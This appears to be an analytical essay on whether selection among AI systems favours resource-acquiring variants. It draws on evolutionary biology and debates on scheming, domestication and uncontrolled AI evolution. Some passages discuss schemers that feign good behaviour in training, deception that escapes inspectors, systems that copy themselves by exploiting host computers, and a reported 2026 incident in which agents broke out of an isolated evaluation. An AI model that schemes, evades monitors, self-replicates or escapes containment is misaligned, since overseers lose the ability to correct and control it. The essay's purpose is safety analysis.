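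The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated a related idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that if an AI system with goals that conflict with ours has a strategy for gaining influence over the long-run future, people with similar resources, and AI systems working for them, have an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. If this is right, people who start with 99 per cent of the world's resources can expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

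Suppose 99 per cent of AI systems are restrained and grow at 3 per cent a year. Another 0.9 per cent are acquisitive and mean to use what they gain to benefit people, and the remaining 0.1 per cent are acquisitive and indifferent to people. Both acquisitive groups grow at 5 per cent a year. After 500 years, they make up more than 99 per cent of the population, but the systems that mean to benefit people still outnumber the indifferent ones by nine to one. If the two acquisitive groups' starting shares had been swapped, the indifferent systems would be ahead by the same ratio.

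Christiano also discussed ways the assumption could fail. For example, AI systems that serve people may be harder to build, and people need to stay alive and safe during the competition. Such handicaps would appear in the equation as differences in growth rates. If helping people lowered the kind systems' annual growth rate by a tenth of a percentage point, their nine-to-one lead would last about 2,200 years, or about 220 years if it lowered the rate by a full point.

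Without a handicap of this kind, selection can make acquisitive systems common but can't determine what they want the resources for. Testing the systems while they expand may not reveal this either, because a patient system that plans to help people and one that doesn't care about them could act alike until they stop expanding. To predict the survivors' goals, we would need to know how common each goal was among the first acquisitive systems.

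## Whether counting possibilities returns through the supply of new variants

A variant missing from the starting population has to arise before it can spread, so selection arguments need a claim about the *supply of variation*, the rates at which new variants of each kind arise. The counting objection applies to the easiest such claim, that acquisitive behaviour can take so many forms that one is bound to appear eventually, because that claim infers a probability from a number of possibilities.

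### Counting schemers and counting bad adders

Belrose and Pope's AI Optimists essay was a response to *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. In his "strict" counting argument, Carlsmith claims that almost any long-term goal could lead a system to scheme, whereas a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. He infers that schemers outnumber non-schemers among the systems that do well in training, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

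Belrose and Pope show that the same reasoning leads to a false prediction about arithmetic. Their example is a network that learns to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has over 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways get nearly all the other problems wrong, yet trained networks learn to solve addition problems they have never seen.

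This happens even though networks are capable of the bad solutions. Other researchers deliberately trained classifiers that got almost all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. The settings of these networks were often close to those of an ordinarily trained network that got 98.5 per cent of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. The rule works for dice because people make them so that each face is equally likely to land up. Elsewhere its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. For example, any event gets a probability of one half if the only two outcomes we count are that it happens and that it doesn't.

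The May 2026 forum post *Counting arguments in AI safety* makes the same point with a puzzle about drawing a random chord across a circle. The probability that the chord is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick the chord's distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random. We can't choose between these answers without knowing how the chord is drawn. The post does concede that if we don't know how AI systems get their goals, we should be uncertain about what those goals will be.

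### Replies to the objection

In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others defended a corrected count. Training adjusts a network's internal settings, and many more combinations of settings produce a simple function than produce any particular complicated one. If we count these combinations instead of functions, we should expect networks to learn addition. One commenter argued that a count of goals weighted this way still gives a bad result, because most of the weight falls on goals that people would not want.

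Another commenter asked what counting still contributed to the argument. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The reply was that "you always need some kind of measure". That is true, but the dispute is then about which measure to use, and the measure has to reflect how likely training is to produce each result. The commenter's evidence on that point came from CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin. When researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agents learned to go for the coin, even though countless stranger goals would have fitted those episodes equally well.

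A more effective reply distinguishes schemers from networks that fail on new examples. A schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its final goal, because doing so serves that goal. Good results on new test problems are therefore much stronger evidence against the failing networks than against schemers. But this reply assumes a system that can already plan and deceive well, and counting possible goals gives no reason to think training produces such a system.

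Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version of the counting argument. On this version, there seem to be many ways for training to end in a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have further reason to think training avoids them. Belrose and Pope answer that there also seemed to be many ways for networks to fail on new examples, yet they mostly don't. This comparison weakens the hazy argument less than they suggest, because someone who knew nothing about neural networks would have been right to take that failure seriously and then change their mind when the evidence came in. The hazy argument is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows little about training, but it can't outweigh evidence about what training does.

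Belrose and Pope doubted that a trained network contains a separate goal, but Belrose later explained that this was only a fallback argument. Anyone who rejects the principle of indifference has to give up the counting argument, whatever they think about goals.

Thorstad's doubts about permuted goals also concern training, which the power-seeking theorems leave out. Thorstad argues that a capable system could learn that it is better to shut itself down than to disempower humanity, even if its moral judgement and training data were far from perfect.

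Thorstad uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it for the right moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a laboratory. Still, a model with randomly rearranged values would be as likely to approve of the tumours as of the cure, and GPT-4o's answers are plainly not random in that way.

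### Whether an acquisitive variant is bound to appear

Selection arguments ask less of a count than Carlsmith's strict argument does. Carlsmith needs schemers to be the likely result of a training run, whereas a selection argument needs only one acquisitive variant to appear and survive. If each new variant has a probability p of being acquisitive, and n variants arise independently, the chance that at least one of them is acquisitive is

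1 − (1 − p)^n

If each new variant independently has a one in a thousand chance of being acquisitive, the chance that at least one is acquisitive is 63 per cent after 1,000 variants and more than 99.99 per cent after 10,000. So showing that training rarely produces acquisitive systems answers Carlsmith's strict argument but not the selection argument.

We cannot work out p, the chance that a new variant will be acquisitive, from the number of possible acquisitive systems. If p is one in a million, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent variants will be acquisitive is only about 1 per cent. If 10,000 firms adapt the same dozen models by the same methods, there may be closer to a dozen independent variants than 10,000. The objection to counting arguments therefore applies in full to the claim that an acquisitive variant must appear because so many are possible.

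There are better reasons to expect such a variant. Hendrycks's example was an unscrupulous firm that tells its agent not to get caught. One such firm is enough to supply the variant, however many other designs it could have chosen, and the evidence that such a firm exists would come from how firms behave.

Even so, a variant that is certain to appear eventually may appear late, after something else has taken over.

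### A race between rare variants

Suppose useful new variants are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next arrives. Biologists call a complete takeover *fixation*. In a population of N systems, a fraction μ (mu) of the copies made in each generation belong to a new variant. Each of its members leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that an existing system leaves, so s is its advantage. About Nμ new members arise per generation, and by Haldane's approximation each has a chance of about 2s of escaping early extinction. Successful ones therefore arrive at a rate of 2Nμs per generation. The odds that variant A succeeds before variant B are the ratio of their rates:

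odds of A before B = (μ_A / μ_B) × (s_A / s_B)

Suppose an acquisitive variant, A, has twice B's advantage but arises a hundredth as often. Its odds are 2 × 1/100, or 1 to 50, so it wins the race about 2 per cent of the time. Doubling either its advantage or the rate at which it arises would improve the odds to 1 to 25, so supply counts as much as fitness. Stronger selection would not help A, because it multiplies both advantages by the same number and leaves the odds unchanged.

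This result comes from *Bias in the Introduction of Variation as an Orienting Factor in Evolution* (2001), by the biologists Lev Yampolsky and Arlin Stoltzfus. They showed that the standard view of mutation's role in evolution assumes the competing variants are already present. That view was that mutation can't steer evolution against selection, because mutation rates are tiny compared with the advantages that selection works on.

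Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, ran the model again with populations of 100 to a million. One variant had a 2 per cent advantage and the other a 1 per cent advantage, but the weaker variant arose up to 1,000 times as often. The results followed the formula closely in populations of 100 and 1,000. They departed from it in larger populations, though the difference in supply still affected which variant won.

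Stoltzfus then started the population with both variants already present, each at 0.5 per cent, and even a thousandfold difference in supply had essentially no effect. Stoltzfus compares this case to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where a customer who prefers cherry takes the cherry pie. The earlier case is like a sushi bar where the dishes pass on a conveyor belt, with five salmon for every tuna. A customer who prefers tuna may still eat mostly salmon there, because the choice is always whether to take the next dish.

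*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) reviews this research and places most of the change from conveyor to buffet between Nμ values of about 0.01 and 1. The boundary may be elsewhere for AI systems, but the same distinction should apply. People make huge numbers of adapted versions of openly available models, so any behaviour that a new prompt or a little extra training can produce probably arises many times in each generation. Differences in growth then determine which behaviour spreads. A behaviour that requires a new large training run may have only a few chances to arise each year, so its supply will matter much more.

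### When the first arrival closes the way

If B spreads first, A can still replace it later by arising among the Bs and outgrowing them. Suppose there are 1,000 systems. B arises once in 100,000 copies and has a 1 per cent advantage over the original systems, while A arises once in ten million copies and has a 2 per cent advantage. A successful B arrives after about 5,000 generations on average. A's advantage over the Bs is then only about 1 per cent, and a successful A takes roughly another 500,000 generations to arrive. A therefore replaces B eventually if conditions stay the same for that long.

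In other cases, B prevents A from replacing it by arriving first. There may be no small change that leads from B to A. Or the Bs may change the environment so that A loses its advantage, for instance by tying up the available hardware or becoming the standard that customers and regulators expect. In this way, a restrained product that arrived first might keep out a more acquisitive rival, or an acquisitive one might keep out a restrained rival that would have grown faster.

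Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, simulated a dead end using RNA, whose sequence of chemical letters determines the shape it folds into. Many sequences fold into the same shape. A population of 1,000 molecules, each 12 letters long, started with one shape, and two other shapes were fitter. Mutations produced the less fit of these two about 45 times as often as the fitter one, and no single mutation led from one to the other. The more frequent shape was much more likely to take over, even when the fitter one had a much larger fitness advantage.

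With molecules of 20 letters, mutation produced some shapes far more often than others. Starting from one common shape, the population typically found the most frequent alternatives in about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the shapes that a single mutation could produce had still not appeared. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take over ten trillion generations.

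Counting possibilities predicts the supply of new variants fairly well. The number of sequences that fold into a shape was a rough guide to how soon the shape appeared, because mutation changes letters regardless of the shape that results. Counting only the sequences one mutation away from those with the current shape was more accurate. Some shapes had a great many sequences overall but none that close.

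Simple forms also tend to have higher counts of this kind. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (2024) says this may explain why so many protein complexes are symmetrical. Hubinger's reply about neural networks has the same structure, since it relies on more parameter settings producing a simple function than a complex one.

A count of possible AI systems could be informative in the same way if it covered the systems developers can reach from existing ones and weighted each by how likely training is to produce it. A list of conceivable goals does not show which systems are within reach or how likely training is to produce them.

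### Evidence from microbes

Biologists have tested how far the supply of mutations shapes adaptation in real organisms. Cano, Rozhoňová and colleagues (*Mutation bias shapes the spectrum of adaptive substitutions*, 2022) collected genetic changes that had spread as yeast and the gut bacterium *E. coli* adapted to laboratory conditions and as tuberculosis bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. They sorted the changes into 354 types and estimated how often mutation produces each type. They assumed that the number of successful changes of a type is proportional to its mutation rate raised to a power β, after allowing for how often the relevant piece of genetic code occurs. A β of 0 would mean that supply has no influence, and a β of 1 would mean that doubling a mutation rate doubles the number of successful changes.

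| Species | Successful changes | β (95% confidence interval) | Correlation between predicted and observed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast | 713 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.68 |
| *E. coli* | 602 | 0.98 (0.71 to 1.25) | 0.41 |
| Tuberculosis | 4,413 | 0.85 (0.31 to 1.37) | 0.16 |

All three estimates are close to 1, so supply had a roughly proportional influence. But supply can have a proportional influence and still be a poor predictor. In tuberculosis, few mutations protect against any given drug, and mutation rates are little help in identifying them. The study also covers only changes that spread, most of which were probably beneficial, so it shows that supply affects which beneficial changes succeed, but not that it can make a harmful change succeed.

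Some of the yeast and *E. coli* changes may have spread only because they sat beside a beneficial one. Cano and colleagues estimate that about 24 per cent of the yeast changes and 13 per cent of the *E. coli* changes spread this way. The influence of supply would remain statistically significant unless those shares reached about 65 per cent in yeast and 44 per cent in *E. coli*.

The 2023 review by Cano and colleagues describes experiments in which the variant that took over most often was not the fittest. In one, a virus adapted 20 separate times, and the most frequent change took over six times but was only the fourth fittest. In another, bacteria evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin. Mutation rates for the resistant variants differed by a factor of 30, while the estimated chance that a variant would take over once it had appeared differed by a factor of about two. The two variants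 that took over most often were in the middle of the fitness range.

The clearest evidence of cause and effect comes from two strains of a soil bacterium that had lost the ability to move. One strain regained movement through the same mutation over 95 per cent of the time, while the other did so through various mutations. The researchers traced the difference to a stretch of DNA that mutates unusually often. The first strain stopped relying on that mutation when they removed this hotspot without changing the protein the DNA encodes, and the second strain began relying on the mutation when they added the hotspot. *Mutational hotspots lead to robust but suboptimal adaptive outcomes in certain environments* (2023) adds that a hotspot can speed up adaptation while hiding fitter alternatives.

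The best-known case of a new variant arriving late comes from the long-term experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of *E. coli*. Their food contained citrate, which the bacteria could not use when oxygen was present. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) recounts that bacteria in one population evolved the ability to use it after 15 years, and their descendants came to dominate that population. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved it.

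The bacteria already had a gene for taking in citrate, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (2012) traced the new ability to a DNA duplication that placed a copy of the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. The takeover was also slow. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) report in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* that bacteria without the ability survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations before dying out.

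Both sides of the argument about AI can use this case. In eleven of the twelve populations, no variant evolved that could use the abundant unused resource. In the twelfth, such a variant appeared only after 15 years, but it still took over.

Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, dispute the common interpretation that the ability to use citrate depended on a rare accident of history. In 2016 their group reported that selecting directly for the ability produced citrate users within about a hundred generations. If they are right, the long wait in Lenski's experiment was due more to the conditions in his flasks than to the difficulty of evolving the ability. An AI developer who rewards a behaviour directly is closer to their situation than to Lenski's.

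### Correcting acquisitive copies

Developers can also act on acquisitive systems after they appear. Suppose each acquisitive system leaves 1 + s copies for every copy that a restrained system leaves, and in each generation developers find a fraction m of the acquisitive copies and retrain them to be restrained. While the acquisitive variant is rare, its share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of

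(1 + s)(1 − m)

A new variant spreads only if its growth factor relative to its rivals, multiplied by the fraction of its copies that developers leave uncorrected, is greater than 1. If the variant has a 10 per cent growth advantage and developers correct 5 per cent of its copies, the result is 1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045, and its share doubles about every 16 generations. If they correct 10 per cent, the result is 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99, and the variant slowly disappears even though it outgrows its rivals before correction. Its share stays constant if developers correct one copy in eleven, or about 9.1 per cent.

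Correction also limits how far the variant spreads, because it produces restrained systems at a higher rate as acquisitive ones become more common. If the variant can spread at all, its share settles at 1 − m(1 + s)/s.

| Copies corrected per generation | Growth factor while rare | Long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1.089 | 89% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 45% |
| 9% | 1.001 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0% |

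In the Price equation, these corrections appear as a negative transmission term. Enough correction makes a growing variant shrink, whereas a small starting share only delays it. The larger the variant's advantage, the more correction is needed. The right-goers in the hallway made three copies for every two their rivals made, so developers would have to correct more than a third of them in every round.

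New acquisitive systems may also keep arising. Suppose that in each generation one restrained copy in a thousand turns acquisitive, perhaps because retraining goes wrong, and developers correct 10 per cent of acquisitive copies. Without any growth advantage, acquisitive systems would settle at about 1 per cent of the population. With a 10 per cent advantage, they would settle at about 6 per cent, even though they could not spread without the new arrivals.

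No step in this model counts possible goals. The growth advantage, the share of copies that developers correct and the rate at which retraining goes wrong could all be measured. For instance, developers could estimate how well they detect acquisitive systems by planting some with known behaviour and seeing how many their inspectors find.

But developers will not catch every kind of acquisitive system equally often. If inspectors never recognise a certain kind, its growth factor stays at 1.10 while the factor for the others falls to 0.99, so the process favours acquisitive systems that escape notice. It would be another counting argument to say that such a system is bound to appear because there are so many ways to escape notice. Evidence that inspectors regularly miss planted systems would be a much better reason for concern.

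### Variation with designers behind it

In the three species Cano and colleagues studied, the most common type of mutation arose about 5 to 15 times as often as the rarest. Developers can create far larger differences in the supply of variants, because they choose training data, rewards and tests with the result in mind. A firm that penalises every attempt to obtain extra computing power may almost never produce a system that makes such attempts, while a firm that rewards its agents for profit and ignores how they earn it may produce acquisitive systems nearly every time. In the race between rare variants, a thousandfold difference in supply would cancel out a thousandfold difference in advantage.

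This power helps developers who know which behaviour they want and can tell when they have it. The CoinRun researchers had noticed that their agents were ignoring the coin, so they could redirect the agents by changing a small share of the training episodes. Until someone notices a mistake of this kind, every developer who uses the same training method may repeat it.

In Schaper and Louis's simulations, frequent shapes often arose several times in quick succession, which improved their chances of taking over. If a popular training method happened to produce acquisitive systems, many of them would appear at about the same time in different firms, and the group would be much less likely to die out by chance than a single system would.

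The supply of beneficial variants also seems to depend on which kinds of mutation were common in the past. In ordinary *E. coli*, about 54 per cent of single-letter mutations are transitions (swaps between chemically similar letters), compared with about 33 per cent if there were no bias. In *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*, Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025) built strains in which the share of transitions ranged from 97 per cent down to 2 per cent. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, strains that favoured normally rare mutations had more beneficial mutations available. Strains that exaggerated the usual bias had up to ten times fewer, apparently because *E. coli* had already used up most of the beneficial mutations of the usual kind.

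AI developers might see the same effect when they change direction. If a firm starts training agents to run businesses after years of improving chatbots, it will try many unexplored changes, and some of the profitable ones may make the agents acquisitive. But a firm that starts rewarding agents for using less computing power might just as easily discover cheap ways to make them thrifty.

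## Whether selection favours resource acquisition in the first place

The third premise of the selection argument is that gaining more resources makes a variant grow faster. This was an assumption in the hallway example. The replicator and Price equations can't support the premise, since both take fitness as an input. An advocate therefore has to explain what makes some AI systems multiply faster than others.

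### Which fitness criteria?

Critics of the power-seeking theorems ask which reward functions real agents are likely to have. Similarly, one can ask which fitness criteria real AI systems are likely to face under selection. This parallel is an inference from how the two arguments work, not an established result, but a small change to the hallway example makes it exact.

Suppose the hallway contains four variants in equal numbers. One always shuts itself down, one always goes left, and the other two each go to a different place on the right. The hallway's owner decides how many copies to make of each variant by assigning the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the four outcomes in some order. With perfect copying, the variant whose outcome is assigned the 3 comes to dominate the population. In 12 of the 24 possible assignments that variant goes right, in six it goes left, and in six it shuts itself down.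 A variant that shuts itself down can still become common because the owner does the copying.

The figures and the calculation are the same as in the theorems' example for optimal policies. Swapping the owner's numbers changes which variant takes over, so this selection process is retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, with the fitness criterion as its parameter. Anyone who argues that acquisitive variants will win because most possible criteria favour them is again counting possibilities, and has to explain why the criteria deserve equal weight. An owner who wants programs that are easy to switch off will tend to give shutdown the 3, so the count is misleading here, as it was for goals.

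A better defence of the premise needs no such count. Suppose each system pays for its own copies and runs for one round. If its income is a, and it spends a fraction r of that income on copies that cost c each, it leaves

f = r × a / c

copies. Nobody chooses a criterion here. If two variants have the same r and the same c, the one with the higher income grows faster, and this is just accounting.

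The other two quantities can still reverse the order. A system that gains 4 units and uses half of them on copies that need 1 unit each makes 2 copies. One that gains 3 units but uses 80 per cent of them on copies makes 2.4. A third that gains 3 units, uses half on copies and needs half as much hardware per copy makes 3. So even here, acquisition raises fitness only if acquisitive systems don't use too much of what they gain on other things and don't need too much more hardware to run.

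The formula also assumes that a system controls its income. Most AI systems earn money for a company, which decides whether to spend it on more copies of the same model. A model that brings in a lot of revenue will probably get more hardware, so earning money for the company raises the model's fitness. But the company may give less hardware to a model that diverts revenue to its own purposes or runs up an enormous computing bill. People worry about these kinds of acquisition, not ordinary commercial success, and whether they raise a model's fitness depends on what the company notices and tolerates.

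### Domestication

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, is mostly about who sets the criterion for selection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders of many kinds of dog killed aggressive animals or stopped them from reproducing, so the gentle ones left more offspring.

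Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference doesn't affect whether selection occurs, but it strongly affects which traits spread, and Hendrycks's conclusion is about traits. They accuse Hendrycks of defining natural selection to include breeding, then drawing conclusions that hold only when no one guides the process.

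Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using Godfrey-Smith's idea of a *Darwinian space*, which arranges populations by how closely they resemble a textbook case of natural selection. In a textbook case, copying is accurate but not perfect, variations are mostly small, and success depends more on an individual's own features than on luck. Empires that grow at different rates without reproducing are a marginal case. So are most computer viruses, which copy themselves but don't mutate. They place AI development towards the margin because firms borrow ideas from each other's products, engineers redesign systems in large leaps, and intelligent people do the selecting.

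The first two of these features make selection less orderly, but they favour neither acquisition nor restraint. A firm can copy a rival's acquisitive agent as easily as a restrained one, and a redesign can make an agent more acquisitive. Boudry and Friederich rightly base most of their argument on the people who do the selecting.

They call a population *domesticated* if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. GPT-4 was fully domesticated, because it did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. A domesticated population can still be dangerous. Some breeders wanted vicious dogs, and an army that selects the deadliest of its autonomous weapons is also domesticating them.

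Hendrycks's best reply is that competition leaves people little choice about what to select. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, whose early critics expected competition to erode safety standards.

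These cases refute the claim that competition always rewards recklessness, but they are weaker evidence about resource acquisition. A plane crash is public, and investigators usually find out who was at fault. An agent that quietly takes more than its share of a network's capacity, or wins contracts by misleading other firms' agents, may benefit its owner while harming outsiders who never trace the harm to its source. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor can, and that its developers understand it less well. They reply that more uses also bring more tests and rules, so each system faces many different selection pressures, all set by people with at least some foresight.

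Boudry and Friederich expect selfish and dangerous AI systems to evolve if such systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money over many generations. They also consider systems that direct their own evolution, and see no reason to think this would be any blinder than human breeding. This is only limited reassurance, because the fitness criterion would then be whatever those systems wanted, and we would have to know their goals to predict the result. Critics of the power-seeking theorems began with the same question of what AI systems would want.

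### Breeders who lose control

In an April 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call an AI system evolvable if its components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They agree with Boudry and Friederich that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, but they doubt that the breeders of AI will stay in control.

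*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected for traits that had no effect on the farmers' ability to control reproduction. A cow bred to give more milk, for example, is no better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people control cows because people have more of it.

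In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The example is weak, because skill at chess doesn't help a system escape control, while skill at writing code, finding security flaws and persuading people might.

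Much of this disagreement is about whether the most capable systems available also tend to be the hardest to control. If they do, developers who select for capability will end up with less controllable systems unless they also select for controllability. If the two traits are unrelated, or if customers pay extra for systems that follow instructions, the problem shrinks or disappears. Boudry cites the analyst Will Rinehart, who argues that competition has pushed AI companies towards better alignment, with successive models scoring higher on alignment tests. Those scores are relevant evidence, provided they reflect how models behave outside tests.

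The other reason for doubt is imperfect control. Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to control AI reproduction will select for the ability to evade that control unless it is 100 per cent effective, just as heavy use of antibiotics kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply. They therefore want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete.

Boudry accepts the mechanism and thinks that self-copying systems, once loose, would probably be very hard to stamp out, because every attempt would favour the ones best at surviving it. But the mechanism doesn't imply that control must be perfect. Smallpox, the one human disease that Boudry credits people with eradicating, disappeared although vaccination never reached everyone, because each case came to cause, on average, fewer than one new case. Resistance also has to arise before it can spread, and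 evading control may itself slow a system's growth, offsetting some of the growth it gains.

### What machine learning selects

In *The Resource Frame* (2026), the engineer Eric Drexler questions an assumption common to the breeder and ecosystem cases, that selection acts on whole AI systems. Drexler argues that in machine learning, selection acts on parameters, architectures, training procedures and datasets, and developers keep whatever performs well on the tasks they care about. An animal has to stay alive long enough to reproduce, so evolution shaped animals to survive. A model doesn't have to preserve anything, because its developers can delete it and still use its architecture, training data or outputs to build the next one.

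It is hard even to say what counts as an individual AI system. A single product may combine dozens of models that start up on demand, do one job and stop. Copies of a deployed model can share updates based on what all of them have encountered, so knowledge accumulates even though no particular copy lasts. Drexler concludes that reproduction, continuity and acting on the world are all necessary for organisms but optional for AI, and that current methods do not produce survival drives by default.

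This is a strong objection to anyone who infers from selection that AI systems will want to survive, but a weaker one to premise 3, because selection does not require individuals to last. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. If a training recipe produces agents that take more than their share of resources, and those agents make money for the firms that use the recipe, the recipe will spread even if each agent runs for an hour and never again. The variant here is the recipe, and its income is the money that firms spend on using it again.

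Drexler accepts that some AI systems will pursue goals of their own. Such behaviour can come from reinforcement learning, from imitation of the people in a model's training data, or from a company's pursuit of profit. Drexler calls these dangers contingent, meaning that they come from design choices people can change. On this view, selection by default favours systems that please people. The danger then resembles that of social media, whose algorithms do harm by holding users' attention very well.

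A system that pleases people also gains users, and through them money and hardware. It would count as an acquisitive variant even if it had no tendency to seek resources. Premise 3 could therefore be true of Drexler's world, with the most resource-rich systems outgrowing the rest, even if the surviving systems tended to flatter people rather than seek resources.

### The July exchange

In July 2026 the *Proceedings* published Boudry's commentary *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed the arguments of his earlier essay. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thought that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close it was. Their answer in the same journal, *Reply to Boudry* (2026), begins with the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of certainty is no excuse for putting off protection against serious harm. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects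 that the principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology. He blames it for premature deaths from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented, and for blindness and stunted growth that a genetically modified rice could have prevented. That dispute is about how to act under uncertainty and provides no evidence about fitness, but three other points in the debate do bear on fitness.

One question is how much it matters that many different parties select AI systems. Müller and colleagues objected that the domestication argument presumes central control, whereas users, hobbyists and competitors all choose which systems to copy and modify. A laboratory may select for docility, and a platform that uses its model may then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. They think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

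Boudry answers that domestication was nearly always decentralised. Thousands of medieval farmers shaped their crops without a common plan, often without realising it. He adds that varied selection criteria make it less likely that every lineage will converge on the same selfish type, just as dogs diverged into spaniels and mastiffs. An agent someone has bred to attack computer networks is dangerous, but its purposes come from that person and not from blind evolution.

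The answer works where the selectors' criteria are independent, but criteria can differ in nearly every respect and still have one thing in common. A bank, a games studio and a shipping company want very different agents, but all three want agents that make money. If taking resources from outsiders helps with that, each of them favours it a little, and their other differences don't cancel the effect. Selectors also compete with each other. A firm that tolerates grasping agents may outgrow a scrupulous one, and it then selects a larger share of all agents by its own criterion. When firms compete in this way, the argument no longer depends on a list of possible criteria, because the firm's income pays for the copies. It depends on whether grasping agents raise a firm's income once customers, courts and regulators have responded, which was the point of the aviation example.

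Second, people can select only on what they see. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that the evaluation of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that evaluators will observe behaviour without understanding what produces it, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, if a system does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing it, but it will happen about a hundred times over a hundred million tasks in use.

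Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but replies that breeders worked this way for thousands of years, choosing dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genes. A developer's mistake has a wider effect than a breeder's, because it goes out with every copy of a model rather than affecting one litter. Even so, a very rare failure has almost no effect on how fast a system grows, so selection neither spreads it nor removes it. Selection on visible behaviour therefore supports premise 3 only where a system gains resources regularly and its inspectors regularly fail to notice.

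Deception is the obvious way for that to happen. Boudry thinks language models that appear to deceive are continuing a story in the style of the human texts they learned from. He also argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future spread does not depend on whether it succeeds. But in the earlier essay he wrote that laboratories invariably respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it. If so, a model's future does depend on whether its developers catch it deceiving. Even if the deception began as imitation, this practice favours both honest models and models whose deception goes undetected.

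*The Selfish Machine* has a better argument on this point. For natural selection to explain the rise of deceptive systems, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without designers responding effectively at any stage. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that. They also suspect that the selection argument is circular, since only a system that is already selfish would hide its selfishness. That suspicion seems misplaced, because someone making a selection argument can assume that a few selfish systems exist, as long as there is evidence for them, and then ask whether they spread.

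The third point concerns copying. The developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained parameters, and anyone can then run, copy and alter them. People still decide to make each copy, so Boudry can fairly say that such models are not feral. But fitness depends less on who decides to make each copy than on whether anyone can prevent an acquisitive variant from being copied. A company that sells access to a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that other people hold.

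When a system copies itself, people no longer decide whether it is copied. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without explicit instructions, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in the host computers to make unauthorised copies. They claim that this ability makes uncontrolled evolution possible, not that evolution produced it. A self-copying system still needs hardware, which it must steal, rent or persuade someone to provide. Its growth would then follow the formula for systems that pay for their own copies. Premise 3 is most secure for systems like this. Boudry, who supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, expects that someone will eventually release one, by accident or on purpose.

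One reader of Boudry's second essay objected that the boundary had already collapsed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a supposedly isolated security evaluation and into Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The incident is good evidence that containment can fail, but it is not yet an example of selection, which would require the agents that broke out to leave more successors like themselves than the agents that stayed.

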